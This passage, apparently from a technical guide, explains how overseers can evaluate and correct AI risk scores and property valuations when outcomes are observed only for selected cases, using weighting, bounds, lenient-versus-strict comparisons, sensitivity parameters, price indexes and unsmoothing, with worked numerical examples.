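*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each case with an observed outcome as 1 ÷ *p* cases, where *p* is the chance of observing the outcome for a case with that record. In the scan example, doctors tested a tenth of the patients the AI didn't flag, so each tested patient in that group counts as ten. The 2 missed cases become 20 and the 81 healthy patients become 810, which recovers the true figures of 80% and 90%.

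Weighting requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being tested and the outcomes to be missing at random. Suppose the doctors tested the same number of unflagged patients but chose them by symptoms that nobody recorded, and so found 10 of the 20 missed cases instead of 2. Weighting turns those 10 into 100, and the AI appears to catch only 44% of cases (80 of 180). Without weighting, it would have appeared to catch 89% (80 of 90), so the correction replaces an estimate that was 9 points too high with one that is 36 points too low.

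Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate is unstable if some cases had a very small chance of being tested. If doctors test 1% of some group, each result counts 100 times, so a single unusual patient can move the whole estimate.

An alternative is to predict the missing outcomes and score the AI on the completed data. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) fill in the outcomes many times, which gives a range for measures such as the AUC instead of one figure. They report that these ranges are generally correctly located even when outcomes are missing not at random. That can't be true of every kind of selection, because nothing in the records in the bail example would lead any method to fill in 40% for the jailed defendants instead of 10%.

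### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts and banks often assign cases to whoever is available. If two loan officers receive similar applicants but one approves more of them, the lenient officer's borrowers include people the strict one would have refused.

Suppose the 1,000 applicants go at random to two officers, 500 each. The lenient officer approves 400, of whom 24 default, and the strict officer approves 200, of whom 6 default. The totals are the same as before, 600 loans and 30 defaults. From the lenient officer's cases alone, the default rate for all applicants lies between 24 ÷ 500 = 4.8% and 124 ÷ 500 = 24.8%. The strict officer's cases give a range of 1.2% to 61.2%. Because both groups are random samples of the same population, the rate must lie within both ranges, so it is between 4.8% and 24.8%, ignoring sampling error. Random assignment has halved the width of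 the earlier range, 3% to 43%, without requiring more data.

Rambachan and colleagues cite economists who go further by extrapolating to an imaginary officer who approves everyone. The default rate among borrowers was 3% at an approval rate of 40% and 6% at 80%, so a straight line through those points reaches 7.5% at 100%. This gives a single estimate instead of a range, but the data don't show that the line stays straight beyond 80%.

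Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same variation to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers, in a method they call *contraction*. For the two loan officers it would go like this:

1. Take the 400 applicants whom the lenient officer approved. All of them have outcomes.
2. Have the AI rank them by risk, without seeing the outcomes.
3. Refuse the riskiest 200, which brings approvals down to the strict officer's level.
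4. Count the defaults among the 200 who remain, and compare them with the strict officer's.

If 4 of the remaining 200 defaulted, the AI's rate would be 4 in 500 applicants, compared with 6 in 500 for the strict officer. A difference of two defaults could easily be due to chance, so a reliable comparison would need many more cases. But the comparison doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, because the AI only refuses people who had already received a loan.

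For the same reason, the method can't evaluate an AI that would approve more people than the most lenient officer. It also tests the AI only in combination with that officer, who has already turned away 100 applicants, perhaps for good reasons that were not in the AI's data. If the AI working alone would approve some of those 100, their outcomes are missing again.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to bail decisions in New York City. In its simulations, an algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly by failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Or it could cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

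Contraction alone can't produce those headline figures, because an algorithm that keeps the jail population constant while changing who is in it must release some people the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in outcomes for those people. Rambachan and colleagues note that Kleinberg's team also repeated the evaluation under different assumptions about how much more often jailed defendants would have failed to appear than released ones. A reader who doubts the 24.7% can start by checking how quickly it shrinks under those assumptions.

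### Limits on what the record leaves out

Rambachan and colleagues turn that kind of check into a general method. The analyst states how much unrecorded factors could matter and calculates what follows, instead of assuming that they don't matter or that they could matter without limit.

For people with a given record *x*, let μ₁(*x*) be the default rate among those with a loan, π₀(*x*) the share without one, and δ(*x*) the difference between the default rate of those without a loan and those with one. The default rate for everyone with that record is then

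μ*(*x*) = μ₁(*x*) + π₀(*x*)δ(*x*).

Only δ is unknown. Setting it to zero gives the missing-at-random answer, and letting it take any possible value gives the worst-case bounds. One way to limit it is to assume that people who did not get a loan would default at most Γ times as often as people with the same record who did. If all 1,000 applicants in the running example had identical records, and refused applicants were between one and two times as likely to default as approved ones, the overall default rate would lie between 5% and 7%.

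Rambachan and colleagues applied this to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of the borrowers defaulted within five months. They built a credit score from the funded loans and asked how its measured performance would change for all applicants:

| Assumption about unfunded applicants | Measure | Result |
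|---|---|---|
| Same risk as funded applicants with the same record | Average Brier score | 0.143 |
| Up to 2 times the risk | Average Brier score | 0.138 to 0.182 |
| Same risk as funded applicants with the same record | AUC | 0.637 |
| Up to 1.5 times the risk | AUC | 0.575 to 0.705 |

The credit score ranks applicants better than chance even if unfunded applicants are 1.5 times as risky as they look. But if 2% of people default, a constant forecast of 2% has a Brier score of about 0.02, so the credit score's probabilities were probably far too high even before accounting for selection.

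The method can also find the point at which a conclusion fails. The average Brier score was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it, so the predictions seemed less accurate for poorer applicants. The two groups' ranges begin to overlap only at a Γ of 1.69. Selection could therefore explain the difference only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same record.

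Somebody still has to judge whether 1.69 is plausible. When Kreditech granted loans without scoring the applicants, the default rate was 1.7 times the usual rate. Much of that increase probably came from risks that were visible in the applicants' records, and Γ covers only the rest. A lender that keeps good records can justify a smaller Γ than one that relies on interviews.

The choice also affects applicants. Rambachan and colleagues built a new score that allowed for a Γ of 2. If the bank funded the safest third, using this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

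### Comparing two systems whatever the missing outcomes are

An overseer may be able to tell whether a new system is better than the current one without knowing the missing outcomes. Suppose both systems predict which of the 1,000 applicants would repay. Among the 600 with known outcomes, the current system is right about 540 and the new one about 570. Among the 400 without known outcomes, the two disagree about only 20 people. Even if the current system is right about all 20, the new one is still ahead by 10. If they disagreed about 50, either system could be ahead.

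Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They study the *fairness-accuracy frontier*, the best achievable trade-offs between a system's error rates for two groups of people and the gap in how it treats them. A system off the frontier could be made more accurate without becoming less fair, or fairer without becoming less accurate. This is relevant to American employment law, under which a hiring test that harms one group may be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

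Their test fills in every missing outcome with the current system's prediction, so the system counts as right in every case nobody can check. If the system still falls short of the frontier, they can construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, and treats the groups no more unequally. They measure unequal treatment by the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions, which can be calculated without knowing any outcomes.

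The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and excludes any kind of case for which the data don't include both a yes and a no. Where outcomes are missing at random, Liu and colleagues locate the frontier itself by inverse-probability weighting and provide tests that allow for sampling error. Their October 2026 draft is purely theoretical, and the tests for the assumption-free version, the software and the first applications are still to come.

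### A new population as well as selected outcomes

A hospital that buys an AI developed elsewhere faces two problems. The developer's hospital has outcomes only for patients its doctors tested, and its patients differ from the buyer's. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines the corrections for both. If patients over 70 are twice as common in the buyer's hospital, and doctors in the developer's hospital tested a quarter of theirs, each tested patient over 70 counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. The estimator also predicts the AI's error from each patient's record and uses the weighted cases to correct that prediction, so small mistakes in the weights or the predictions matter less.

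Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on intensive-care records from a US database of more than 200,000 admissions. One hospital with typical patients served as the source, and three others, whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity, served as targets. The first experiment used real patients but simulated their outcomes, so the estimates could be compared with a true answer. In the simulation, older patients were at higher risk and less likely to have an outcome on record. The estimator had the smallest bias in all three target hospitals, while methods that corrected for only one of the problems were biased. Its advantage in total error was less consistent, and in each of two hospitals one of the simpler methods did about as well.

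The second experiment used real laboratory results, which exist only if a clinician ordered the test. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, the combined method estimated a significantly larger error at two of the target hospitals than the source hospital's figures suggested. Nobody can say which estimate is right, because the untested patients have no results.

The method relies on four assumptions. The record must include every factor that affects both testing and outcomes, patients with the same record must have the same risk in both hospitals, every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested, and the new hospital must not have many patients of a kind that is rare in the old one. Ulichney and Coston violated each assumption in turn in simulations. The estimator still performed fairly well when the last two were violated. Violating either of the first two, which the data can't directly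 test, made every method increasingly biased.

### Heart patients ranked backward

The study by Schubert and colleagues shows how badly an unrecorded factor can mislead. They trained three AI models to read emergency-department electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models predicted whether doctors would insert a stent or perform a bypass within ten days. Either procedure is a sign of *acute coronary syndrome*, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The hospital had this outcome only for the 2,437 visits that led to catheterization, an invasive examination of the arteries. Another 65,854 visits led to neither catheterization nor a stress test.

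The models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients. For the untested patients, Schubert and colleagues used major cardiovascular events within 30 days as a proxy, and the AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478. This is worse than guessing, because patients the models rated high-risk tended to have fewer events than those they rated low-risk.

The explanation involves *unstable angina*, a form of the syndrome that can leave the ECG normal. Suppose 5% of patients have it, whatever their ECG looks like. Doctors catheterize 90% of patients with an alarming ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they catheterize 90% of those with unstable angina, who have worrying symptoms, and 10% of the others. Of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, they therefore catheterize 45 of the 50 who have unstable angina and 95 of the 950 who don't. Among catheterized patients, 32% of those with a normal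 ECG have unstable angina, compared with 5% of those with an alarming one. A model trained on catheterized patients will associate a normal ECG with higher risk, even though only 5 of the 860 uncatheterized patients with a normal ECG have unstable angina.

Schubert and colleagues checked this with a second dataset of 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They trained a separate model for each form of the syndrome and applied it to the American patients. For three kinds of heart attack, the AUCs among untested patients were between 0.680 and 0.709. For unstable angina, the AUC was 0.310. In the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk of unstable angina, 34.3% had a major event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% in the tenth with the highest. A model for the whole syndrome mixed the two patterns and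 had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing.

Part of this reversal may come from the change of outcome. The unstable-angina model had an AUC of 0.402 for major events among *catheterized* patients, so it ranked them backward too. Major events are also an imperfect stand-in for missed cases, since some people with a missed case recover and others have events for unrelated reasons.

A simulation avoids that difficulty because the true outcomes are known. When the doctors' choices depended on symptoms the model couldn't see, the AUC among untested patients was 0.378. Weighting by the chance of a test, estimated from the ECG alone, left the AUC unchanged. Weighting by the true chance, which took the symptoms into account, raised it to 0.638. Training only on the kind of disease that the ECG can show worked equally well for ranking, but it requires records that distinguish this kind from the kind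 the ECG can't show. So an overseer who can't get the missing information can still narrow the prediction target to what the AI's inputs can reveal.

### Groups nobody has ever observed

Some groups have no observed outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Weighting can't help with such a group, because it has no members with observed outcomes to weight more heavily.

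Suppose a lender has always refused applicants with no credit history, who are 100 of its 1,000 applicants. It estimates that 8% of the other 900 default. The accuracy of that estimate depends on its own assumptions, not on the missing group. For all 1,000 applicants, the lender can say only that the default rate is between 7.2% and 17.2%. It can still show that one AI makes fewer errors than another, provided the two disagree about few enough of the 100. But if the AI gives these applicants a 12% risk of default, the lender has no outcomes to check that figure against. The AI has extrapolated from people who do have a credit history, and good results on those people are little evidence that the extrapolation works.

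De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose filling in missing outcomes using experts' judgment. If experts nearly always make the same decision about some kind of case, the analyst assumes they are right and records the outcome their decision implies. They tested this on records of the first call about each of 47,305 children to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county learns whether a child later enters foster care only if a call worker orders an investigation. The researchers filled in "no placement" wherever the estimated chance of an investigation was below 5%.

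It made almost no difference to overall performance on the real data, because workers dismissed few kinds of call with that much consistency. In a partly simulated version, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the calls that workers had confidently dismissed, and the usual evaluation didn't reveal the problem. But the simulation assumed that the workers were right about those calls, so it can't show that real workers are right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out.

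The problem is most extreme for patients who are comatose after a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, nobody will learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates a model's predictions for these patients with standard accuracy measures where the outcome is certain. For the other patients, it compares the predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Similarly, for applicants without a credit history, a lender could report a separate figure that measures the model's agreement with the lender's loan officers, not its accuracy in predicting defaults.

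## Using an index built from few sales to correct many estimates

An overseer can use a few outcomes to correct an AI's other estimates, as well as to score it. If the buildings that sell go for 6% more than the AI estimated, its estimates for the unsold buildings are probably also too low, and the overseer can raise them. Property researchers already do something similar when they build a price index from the few buildings that sell and use it to update the value of the whole stock.

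### Three ways to build a price index

The simplest index is the average price of whatever sold each quarter, but that average can change because different kinds of houses sold, even if prices didn't change. The *Handbook on Residential Property Prices Indices (RPPIs)*, a guide for statistical agencies, illustrates this with 2,289 detached houses that sold in a small Dutch town between 2005 and mid-2008. The median price was 17.6% above its early-2005 level in the second quarter of 2006, but only 6.9% above it a quarter later. Over the same period, an index that adjusted for plot size, floor area and age rose from 7.6% to 9.5% above its early-2005 level.

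Commercial buildings vary even more than houses. *A Simplified Transactions Based Index (TBI) for NCREIF Production* (Geltner, 2011) describes a Standard & Poor's index of average prices per square foot that launched in 2007. It was discontinued at the end of 2008, after failing to show a significant fall during that year's crash.

*Hedonic regression* deals with the problem by estimating how much each characteristic of a building adds to its price:

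ln *p* = β₀ + δₜ + Σβₖ*z*ₖ + ε.

Here *p* is the sale price, each *z*ₖ is a recorded characteristic such as floor area, and βₖ is its effect. δₜ is the coefficient on a *dummy variable*, which equals 1 for sales in quarter *t* and 0 for all others. If δₜ is 0.10, a building with given characteristics sells in quarter *t* for e^0.10, or about 1.105, times its price in the base quarter. The same equation gives a value for any building whose characteristics are on record, even if it has not sold.

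The method cannot adjust for features that the sales records leave out. If this quarter's sales happen to be on better streets and the records don't include the street, the index will show a price rise that did not happen. Plot size, floor area and age explained 80% to 90% of the variation in prices in the Dutch town, but the handbook suggests that location mattered little there because the town is small and flat. Haurin found hundreds of hedonic studies of houses but only a handful of commercial property, where sales are few and each building needs a long description.

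The *repeat-sales* method avoids descriptions by comparing each building with itself:

ln(*p*ₜ/*p*ₛ) = γₜ − γₛ + error,

where the building sold in period *s* and again in period *t*, and γ is the logarithm of the index. Suppose one building sells for $5.0 million in 2020 and $5.5 million in 2022, and another for $8.0 million in 2021 and $8.4 million in 2022. Prices rose 10% over the two years and 5% in the second, so they rose about 4.8% in the first, although neither building sold in both 2020 and 2021.

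This method ignores every building that has sold only once, and it assumes that the others have not changed between sales. Buildings that sell often may also be unusual. The handbook cites a Dutch finding that houses resold within a year showed relatively strong price increases. Later sales can also change past figures. If one building bought in 2020 and another bought in 2021 both sell in 2026, their prices provide new evidence about growth between 2020 and 2021, and the index for 2021 changes.

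Haurin considered repeat-sales indexes impossible in practice for the commercial datasets of the time, but they are now possible, at least for the largest databases. MSCI (2025) publishes more than 350, covering 15 countries.

*Appraisal-ratio* methods use an existing valuation in place of the description. The best-known version, the sale price appraisal ratio (SPAR), divides the total price of the houses sold in a period by their total appraised value at a fixed earlier date, then divides the result by the same ratio for the base period. If houses sold in 2020 for 1.05 times their official valuations, and houses sold in 2022 for 1.26 times theirs, prices rose 20% (1.26 ÷ 1.05). This holds even if the valuations were all 5% too low.

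The method's weakness is that it relies on valuations being equally good for the houses that sell in each period. A renovation after the valuation date also looks like a price rise. In practice the method has done well. New Zealand has used it since the early 1960s, and *A house price index based on the SPAR method* (de Vries, den Haan and colleagues, 2007) lists Sweden and Denmark as users too. *A Simple Alternative House Price Index Method* found that the method's results for three urban areas closely resembled those of hedonic indexes.

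The simple ratio also works with few sales. De Haan and Hendriks drew random samples of 50 sales a month from the roughly 15,000 in the Netherlands. With these samples, the ratio was almost as precise as a method that regresses prices on appraisals.

### The transactions-based index

SPAR compares prices with valuations from one fixed date, so its ratio measures growth in the market. If appraisers keep updating their valuations, the ratio instead measures how far the appraisals have drifted from prices. An overseer of an AI that revalues buildings every quarter needs to measure this drift.

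Fisher, Geltner and Pollakowski (2005), in *A Quarterly Transactions-Based Index of Institutional Real Estate Investment Performance*, used it to build an index from the properties in NCREIF's database. They published the final version in 2007. Its central equation is

ln *P* = *a* ln *A* + βₜ + ε,

where *P* is the sale price, *A* is the building's appraised value two quarters earlier, and βₜ is the coefficient on a dummy for the quarter of the sale. The appraisal already reflects the building's size, location and condition, and most of the movement in the market. According to Geltner, *a* comes out very close to 1. That leaves βₜ to measure the drift. If *a* is exactly 1 and βₜ is 0.05, buildings are selling for about 5% more than their appraisals.

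The 2007 version had 4,572 usable sales among 142,973 *property-quarters* (one property observed for one quarter), or 3.2%, and averaged roughly 50 sales a quarter. With so few sales, it matters that this regression had to estimate little more than one number per quarter. An ordinary hedonic regression would have had to estimate the effects of many property characteristics from the same sales.

The method calculates the transactions-based index by multiplying the appraisal-based index from two quarters earlier by the drift. Suppose the appraisal-based index was 196 three quarters ago and 200 two quarters ago, and buildings sold for 1.04 times their appraisals from two quarters earlier last quarter and 1.05 times this quarter. The transactions-based index was then 203.8 last quarter (196 × 1.04) and is 210 now (200 × 1.05), a rise of 3.0%. About two percentage points of that rise come from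 higher appraisals and one from the increase in drift.

Fisher and colleagues point out that the same equation can revalue every property in the database each quarter, including the thousands that have not sold. NCREIF's confidentiality rules forbid publishing those values, but an AI's operator would be free to use its own individual values.

They also argue that the index behaves sensibly, because it dipped after the stock market crash of 1987, the attacks of September 2001 and several other shocks that did not produce losses in the appraisal-based index. This is weak support, because an index built from so few sales will dip fairly often by chance, and it's easy to find bad news near most dips.

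A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. NCREIF did not want to run a regression every quarter, so Geltner proposed averaging the ratios of price to appraisal and multiplying the appraisal-based index by that average. For all property types together, the two versions showed no economically significant difference from 2001 to 2010. An overseer could therefore run the simpler method in a spreadsheet.

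NCREIF adopted the simplified version. According to CAIA, an association for investment analysts, sales were too few to publish it for combinations of region and property type. NCREIF (2025) reports that around 500 of some 12,000 properties, or about 4%, now sell each year, and does not list a transactions-based index among its products.

### Filtering noise and freezing the history

When few buildings sell, one odd price can move the measured drift by several points. Fisher and colleagues reduced this noise with a form of *ridge regression*, which pulls an estimate toward a value chosen in advance and pulls harder when there are fewer data. In the simplest version,

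filtered drift = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*) × average drift,

where *n* is the number of sales and *k* sets the strength of the filter. With *k* at 10, an average drift of 6% becomes 5% if it comes from 50 sales, but only 2% if it comes from 5. This version pulls the drift toward zero, so when sales are scarce the analyst mostly trusts the appraisals.

The filter also removes real changes, and it removes the most in a slump, when there are few sales and appraisals are furthest from prices. In Cannon and Cole's data, buildings with external appraisals from 2008 sold for 20.2% less than those appraisals. With only five sales, the filter above would have reduced that drift to −6.7%. An overseer who uses a filter should publish the unfiltered figure next to the filtered one.

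Geltner reports that the filter made no appreciable difference to the all-property index after its early years, so MIT, which produced the index, stopped using it there. The indexes for single property types still needed the filter, and even with it they looked increasingly doubtful when sales collapsed in 2008 and 2009, especially the retail index, which had the fewest sales. An alternative is to model how prices move over time, so that each quarter's estimate also uses information from neighboring quarters. *The Dynamics of Liquidity in Commercial Property Markets* (van Dijk and Geltner, 2020) does this with repeat sales and obtains estimates for individual metropolitan areas.

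Each new quarter of sales also changes a regression's estimates for earlier quarters, because all the estimates share the coefficient *a*. MIT treated each year's figures as preliminary until the year-end update, then froze them. Geltner explains that users wanted permanent reference levels and that NCREIF's own index was frozen too. The revisions had generally been small, so freezing the figures reduced accuracy only slightly.

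Another reason for an AI's overseer to freeze the corrections is to keep a record of what people relied on. If a lender relied on a correction of +6% in March and later sales suggest it should have been +3%, the overseer should keep the March figure to show what the lender had to go on, and the revised one to show how wrong the March figure was.

### What a correction fixes

Suppose an AI values many buildings at $10.0 million each and three of them sell, for 1.06, 1.02 and 1.10 times their estimates. Three sales are far too few to rely on, but they keep the arithmetic short. The average of the logarithms of the ratios is (0.0583 + 0.0198 + 0.0953) ÷ 3 = 0.0578, and e^0.0578 is 1.059. The overseer therefore raises every unsold estimate by about 5.9%, to $10.59 million. Applying the same correction to the three sold buildings shows what it does:

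| Sale price | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| $10.6 million | +6.0% | 0.0% |
| $10.2 million | +2.0% | −3.7% |
| $11.0 million | +10.0% | +3.8% |

The correction cuts the average error from 6% to almost zero, but the errors still span about 8 percentage points because it removes only the part of the error that all the buildings share. It even makes some estimates worse. An unsold building that is really worth $9.5 million was 5% below its original estimate and is more than 10% below its corrected one.

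In general, each building's error is the shared drift, *d*, plus an individual part with standard deviation *s*. The typical error on one building, measured as a root mean square, is √(*d*² + *s*²) before the correction and about *s* after it. If *d* is 5% and *s* is 14%, the error falls from 14.9% to 14%, which the owner of one building would hardly notice. In the total value of a fund with 1,000 buildings, the individual errors mostly cancel, so removing the 5% drift matters a great deal. In a crash where *d* is −20%, the correction helps the single owner too, cutting the typical error from 24.4% to 14%.

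Cannon and Cole found much smaller errors for whole portfolios than for single buildings, which suggests that ordinary years are closer to the 5% case. Reducing the part of the error specific to each building takes information about that building, such as the 50 facts that Deppner and colleagues gave their model.

### Why appraisals lag

Drift often arises because appraisers move only part of the way from their last figure to the current market value. Economists describe this *smoothing* with a partial-adjustment formula:

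*A*ₜ = α*V*ₜ + (1 − α)*A*ₜ₋₁,

where *A*ₜ is this quarter's appraisal, *V*ₜ is the market value and α is the share of the gap that the appraiser closes. Suppose a building's value drops from $10.0 million to $8.0 million and stays there. If α is 0.25, the next four appraisals are $9.5 million, $9.13 million, $8.84 million and $8.63 million. After a year the appraisal is still 8% too high.

In a steadily rising or falling market, appraisals trail values by (1 − α) ÷ α quarters, or three quarters if α is 0.25. Fisher cites research by Geltner and others that puts the lag of NCREIF's appraisal-based returns at roughly two to four quarters, which corresponds to an α of one-third to one-fifth.

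Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that using old sales often gives an appraiser the smallest error on a single building, even though it makes the estimate lag the market. Suppose comparable buildings sell at prices that typically differ from market value by 10%, the market moves by about 4% a quarter, and one comparable building sells each quarter. An appraiser who relies only on the latest sale has a typical error of 10%. Averaging the last four sales reduces it to 6.2%, because averaging removes more error than the older prices add. If 50 comparable buildings sold each quarter, using only the latest quarter's sales would give the smallest error.

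An index maker can use every sale in the market, while each appraiser has only a few sales of similar buildings. Thousands of appraisals can therefore each be as accurate as possible and still add up to a total that lags badly, because adding them together cancels the noise but not the lag. Correcting the lag in the total makes more sense than telling every appraiser to ignore last year's sales.

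Some of the lag comes from figures that nobody has updated. Gyourko points out in *Real Estate Returns in Public and Private Markets* that even perfectly accurate appraisers would produce a lagging index if they valued each building only once a year. Between 1978 and 2002, the variance of NCREIF's quarterly returns was between 1.0 and 1.3 in the first three quarters of the year and 5.6 in the fourth, when most institutions ordered their appraisals.

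### Undoing the smoothing

If α is known, an analyst can rearrange the formula to recover the market value:

*V*ₜ = (*A*ₜ − (1 − α)*A*ₜ₋₁) ÷ α.

For the building above, the first appraisal after the fall gives (9.5 − 0.75 × 10.0) ÷ 0.25 = $8.0 million, which is correct. This *unsmoothing* needs no sales of its own. Fisher and Geltner compared a version of it with a repeat-sales index in *De-lagging the NCREIF index*. They found that unsmoothing used more information and avoided much of the selection bias, because it draws on every property, not only those that sold.

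The result depends heavily on α. If the appraiser closes half the gap, the first appraisal is $9.0 million. An analyst who still assumes α is 0.25 will calculate a market value of $6.0 million, which is 25% too low. The formula also assumes that α is the same in every period and for every building, which is unlikely given the rush of appraisals in the fourth quarter.

Analysts often estimate α by assuming that true market returns are unpredictable. Any persistence in appraisal-based returns must then come from smoothing, and the correlation between one period's return and the next equals 1 − α. Haurin's figures for 1984 to 2001 provide a check on this method. The yearly correlation for the appraisal-based index was 0.80, which implies an α of 0.20 a year. That would mean an average lag of four years and a standard deviation of about 15.7% in true returns, three times the 5.2% in the appraisals.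 But the index of sale prices had a standard deviation of only 9.6%, and the lag that Fisher cites is no more than a year.

The simple formula therefore overcorrects here. Chance may partly explain this, since 18 years is a short record, and the carried-forward appraisals may also contribute. Before using the unsmoothed values, an overseer should compare them with any available sales.

### An AI anchored on its own estimates

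An AI could smooth its valuations as human appraisers do, for example if the operator includes last quarter's valuation in the model's instructions or discourages large revisions because clients dislike them. The evidence on smoothing comes from human appraisals, so an overseer should test an AI for it before assuming it occurs.

The cheapest test, which needs no sales, is to have the model value the same buildings twice, once with its previous estimates in view and once without. Suppose it values a building at $8.0 million without the old figure and at $9.5 million after seeing an old figure of $10.0 million. The second valuation has moved only a quarter of the way from $10.0 million to $8.0 million, so α is 0.25. Repeating this for all 1,000 buildings would measure the anchoring precisely. It would not show which valuation is more accurate, because giving some weight to past estimates can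 be sensible when current evidence is limited.

Sales can help show whether anchoring is the main problem. Under the partial-adjustment formula, the amount still missing from an estimate is (1 − α) ÷ α times its latest revision. If α is 0.25 and the AI has just raised its estimate for a building from $10.0 million to $10.2 million, the implied market value is $10.8 million. The overseer can check whether buildings sell for more than their estimates when the AI has recently raised those estimates, and for less when it has recently lowered them. If sales don't show this pattern, anchoring is probably not the main problem.

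A model's estimates can also lag behind the market when it isn't shown its old ones. If it relies on prices from its training data and the operator gives it no recent sales, its errors will grow for as long as prices keep moving in one direction. Unsmoothing would not help in that case, because the estimates aren't moving toward current prices at all. A correction based on sales would work with either cause of lag.

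### Running the correction on an AI

For the 1,000 buildings in the running example, an overseer could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze every estimate each quarter, along with the model version.
2. When a building sells, divide its price by the estimate frozen two quarters earlier, before an offer is likely to have influenced it.
3. Average the logarithms of the quarter's ratios, filter the result if there are few sales, and convert it back into a ratio.
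4. Multiply the two-quarter-old estimates of the unsold buildings by that ratio to get their current values.
5. Record the correction, and test it on the next quarter's sales.

An easy mistake at step 4 is to apply the ratio to the AI's latest estimates. Suppose prices have risen 6% in two quarters and the AI has already raised its figures by 4%. Multiplying the new figures by 1.06 would put them 10.2% above the old ones, counting most of the rise twice. The latest estimates should instead be multiplied by 1.06 ÷ 1.04, an increase of 1.9%. For the same reason, the operator should not show the corrected values to the AI as if they were its own earlier estimates.

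Step 5 matters because a correction always removes the average error on the sales used to calculate it, so only later sales can show whether the correction works.

Equal weights usually give a steadier estimate of a shared drift than value weights do. Geltner compares this to diversification. If one building is worth more than the other 79 sold buildings together, a value-weighted average mostly reflects that building. A fund whose largest buildings drift differently from the rest may still want both versions.

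For risk scores, the overseer can correct the odds instead of the price. Suppose a lender's AI gives each of a large group of borrowers a 10% risk of default, and 12% of them default. The actual odds of default were 0.136, which is 1.23 times the predicted odds of 0.111. Multiplying the odds of every new estimate by 1.23 turns a risk of 2% into 2.4% and a risk of 50% into 55%. As with buildings, this leaves the ranking of borrowers unchanged, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

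### When the correction fails

Suppose the operator replaces the model on 1 April. For the next two quarters, the operator can use sales to measure only the old model's drift, because each sale is compared with an estimate frozen two quarters earlier. If the old model's estimates were 5.9% too low and the new model's are accurate, applying the old correction to the new estimates makes them 5.9% too high.

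The operator can build a bridge between the old and new models by having both value all 1,000 buildings on the day of the change. If the new model's figures average 4% higher, they still need a correction of about 1.8% (1.059 ÷ 1.04). The bridge requires no sales, but it only converts one average into another. If the new model values offices higher and shops lower than the old one, the operator needs a separate bridge for each. The two models may also drift differently afterwards, so the overseer should treat the bridged correction as temporary.

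If none of the 50 hotels among the 1,000 buildings has sold, any correction to their values has to come from other buildings. Geltner recommends this for property types with few sales, assuming that the gap between prices and appraisals does not differ systematically between types. The resulting indexes were less noisy. However, Geltner warns that they make property types appear to move together more than they really do, because all the types share the same quarterly correction.

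The assumption can fail badly. In Kakka and Vargas's figures for 2025, the Canadian and Swiss gaps had opposite signs and the global gap was close to zero, so a pooled correction would have barely changed either country's error.

A compromise is to reuse the ridge formula but pull each segment toward the pooled drift instead of zero. Suppose the pooled drift is +6%, *k* is 12, and four shops sell for an average of 2% less than their estimates. The shops' correction is then (4 × −2% + 12 × 6%) ÷ 16, or +4%. The hotels, with no sales, get the full 6%. The overseer should mark that figure as an assumption, because the data contain no evidence about hotels.

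*The AI's errors can differ between sold and unsold buildings.* Suppose owners refurbish their buildings shortly before selling, and the AI has no record of the work. The 80 buildings that sell go for 6% more than it estimated, while its estimates for the 920 unsold buildings are accurate. The correction raises all 920 estimates by 6%. If those buildings are worth $10.0 million each, it overvalues them by $552 million. Testing the correction on the next quarter's sales will not reveal the mistake, because those owners will have refurbished too.

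Geltner reports that adjusting for selection had only a very minor effect on the transactions-based index, but selection bias may be a bigger problem for an AI with sparser records than the appraisers had. Inspecting 30 randomly chosen unsold buildings would probably show that few had been refurbished. More sales could not show this, because they only add data on buildings that sold.

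## How much a small set of outcomes can establish

Even if the 80 buildings that sold were a fair sample of the 1,000, a different 80 would have produced a somewhat different average error. An overseer needs to know how large that difference could be before drawing any conclusions from the result.

### What 80 sales can measure

Suppose the AI's signed errors have a standard deviation of 16%, as in the earlier examples. The average of *n* independent errors then has a standard error of 16% ÷ √*n*, or about 1.8% for 80 sales. A 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.5 percentage points either way. If the 80 errors average −2%, the AI's true bias could plausibly be anything from −5.5% to +1.5%, so the overseer can't tell whether the AI tends to value buildings too high or too low.

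Halving the margin takes four times as many sales. A margin of one point would take almost 1,000 sales, as many as there are buildings in the stock.

The same 80 sales measure some things more precisely than others. If the errors follow a bell curve, the sales estimate the average absolute error to within about 2.1 points. For two AIs that valued the same buildings, the margin on the difference between their biases is even smaller, at 1.6 points, if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, because most of the noise cancels.

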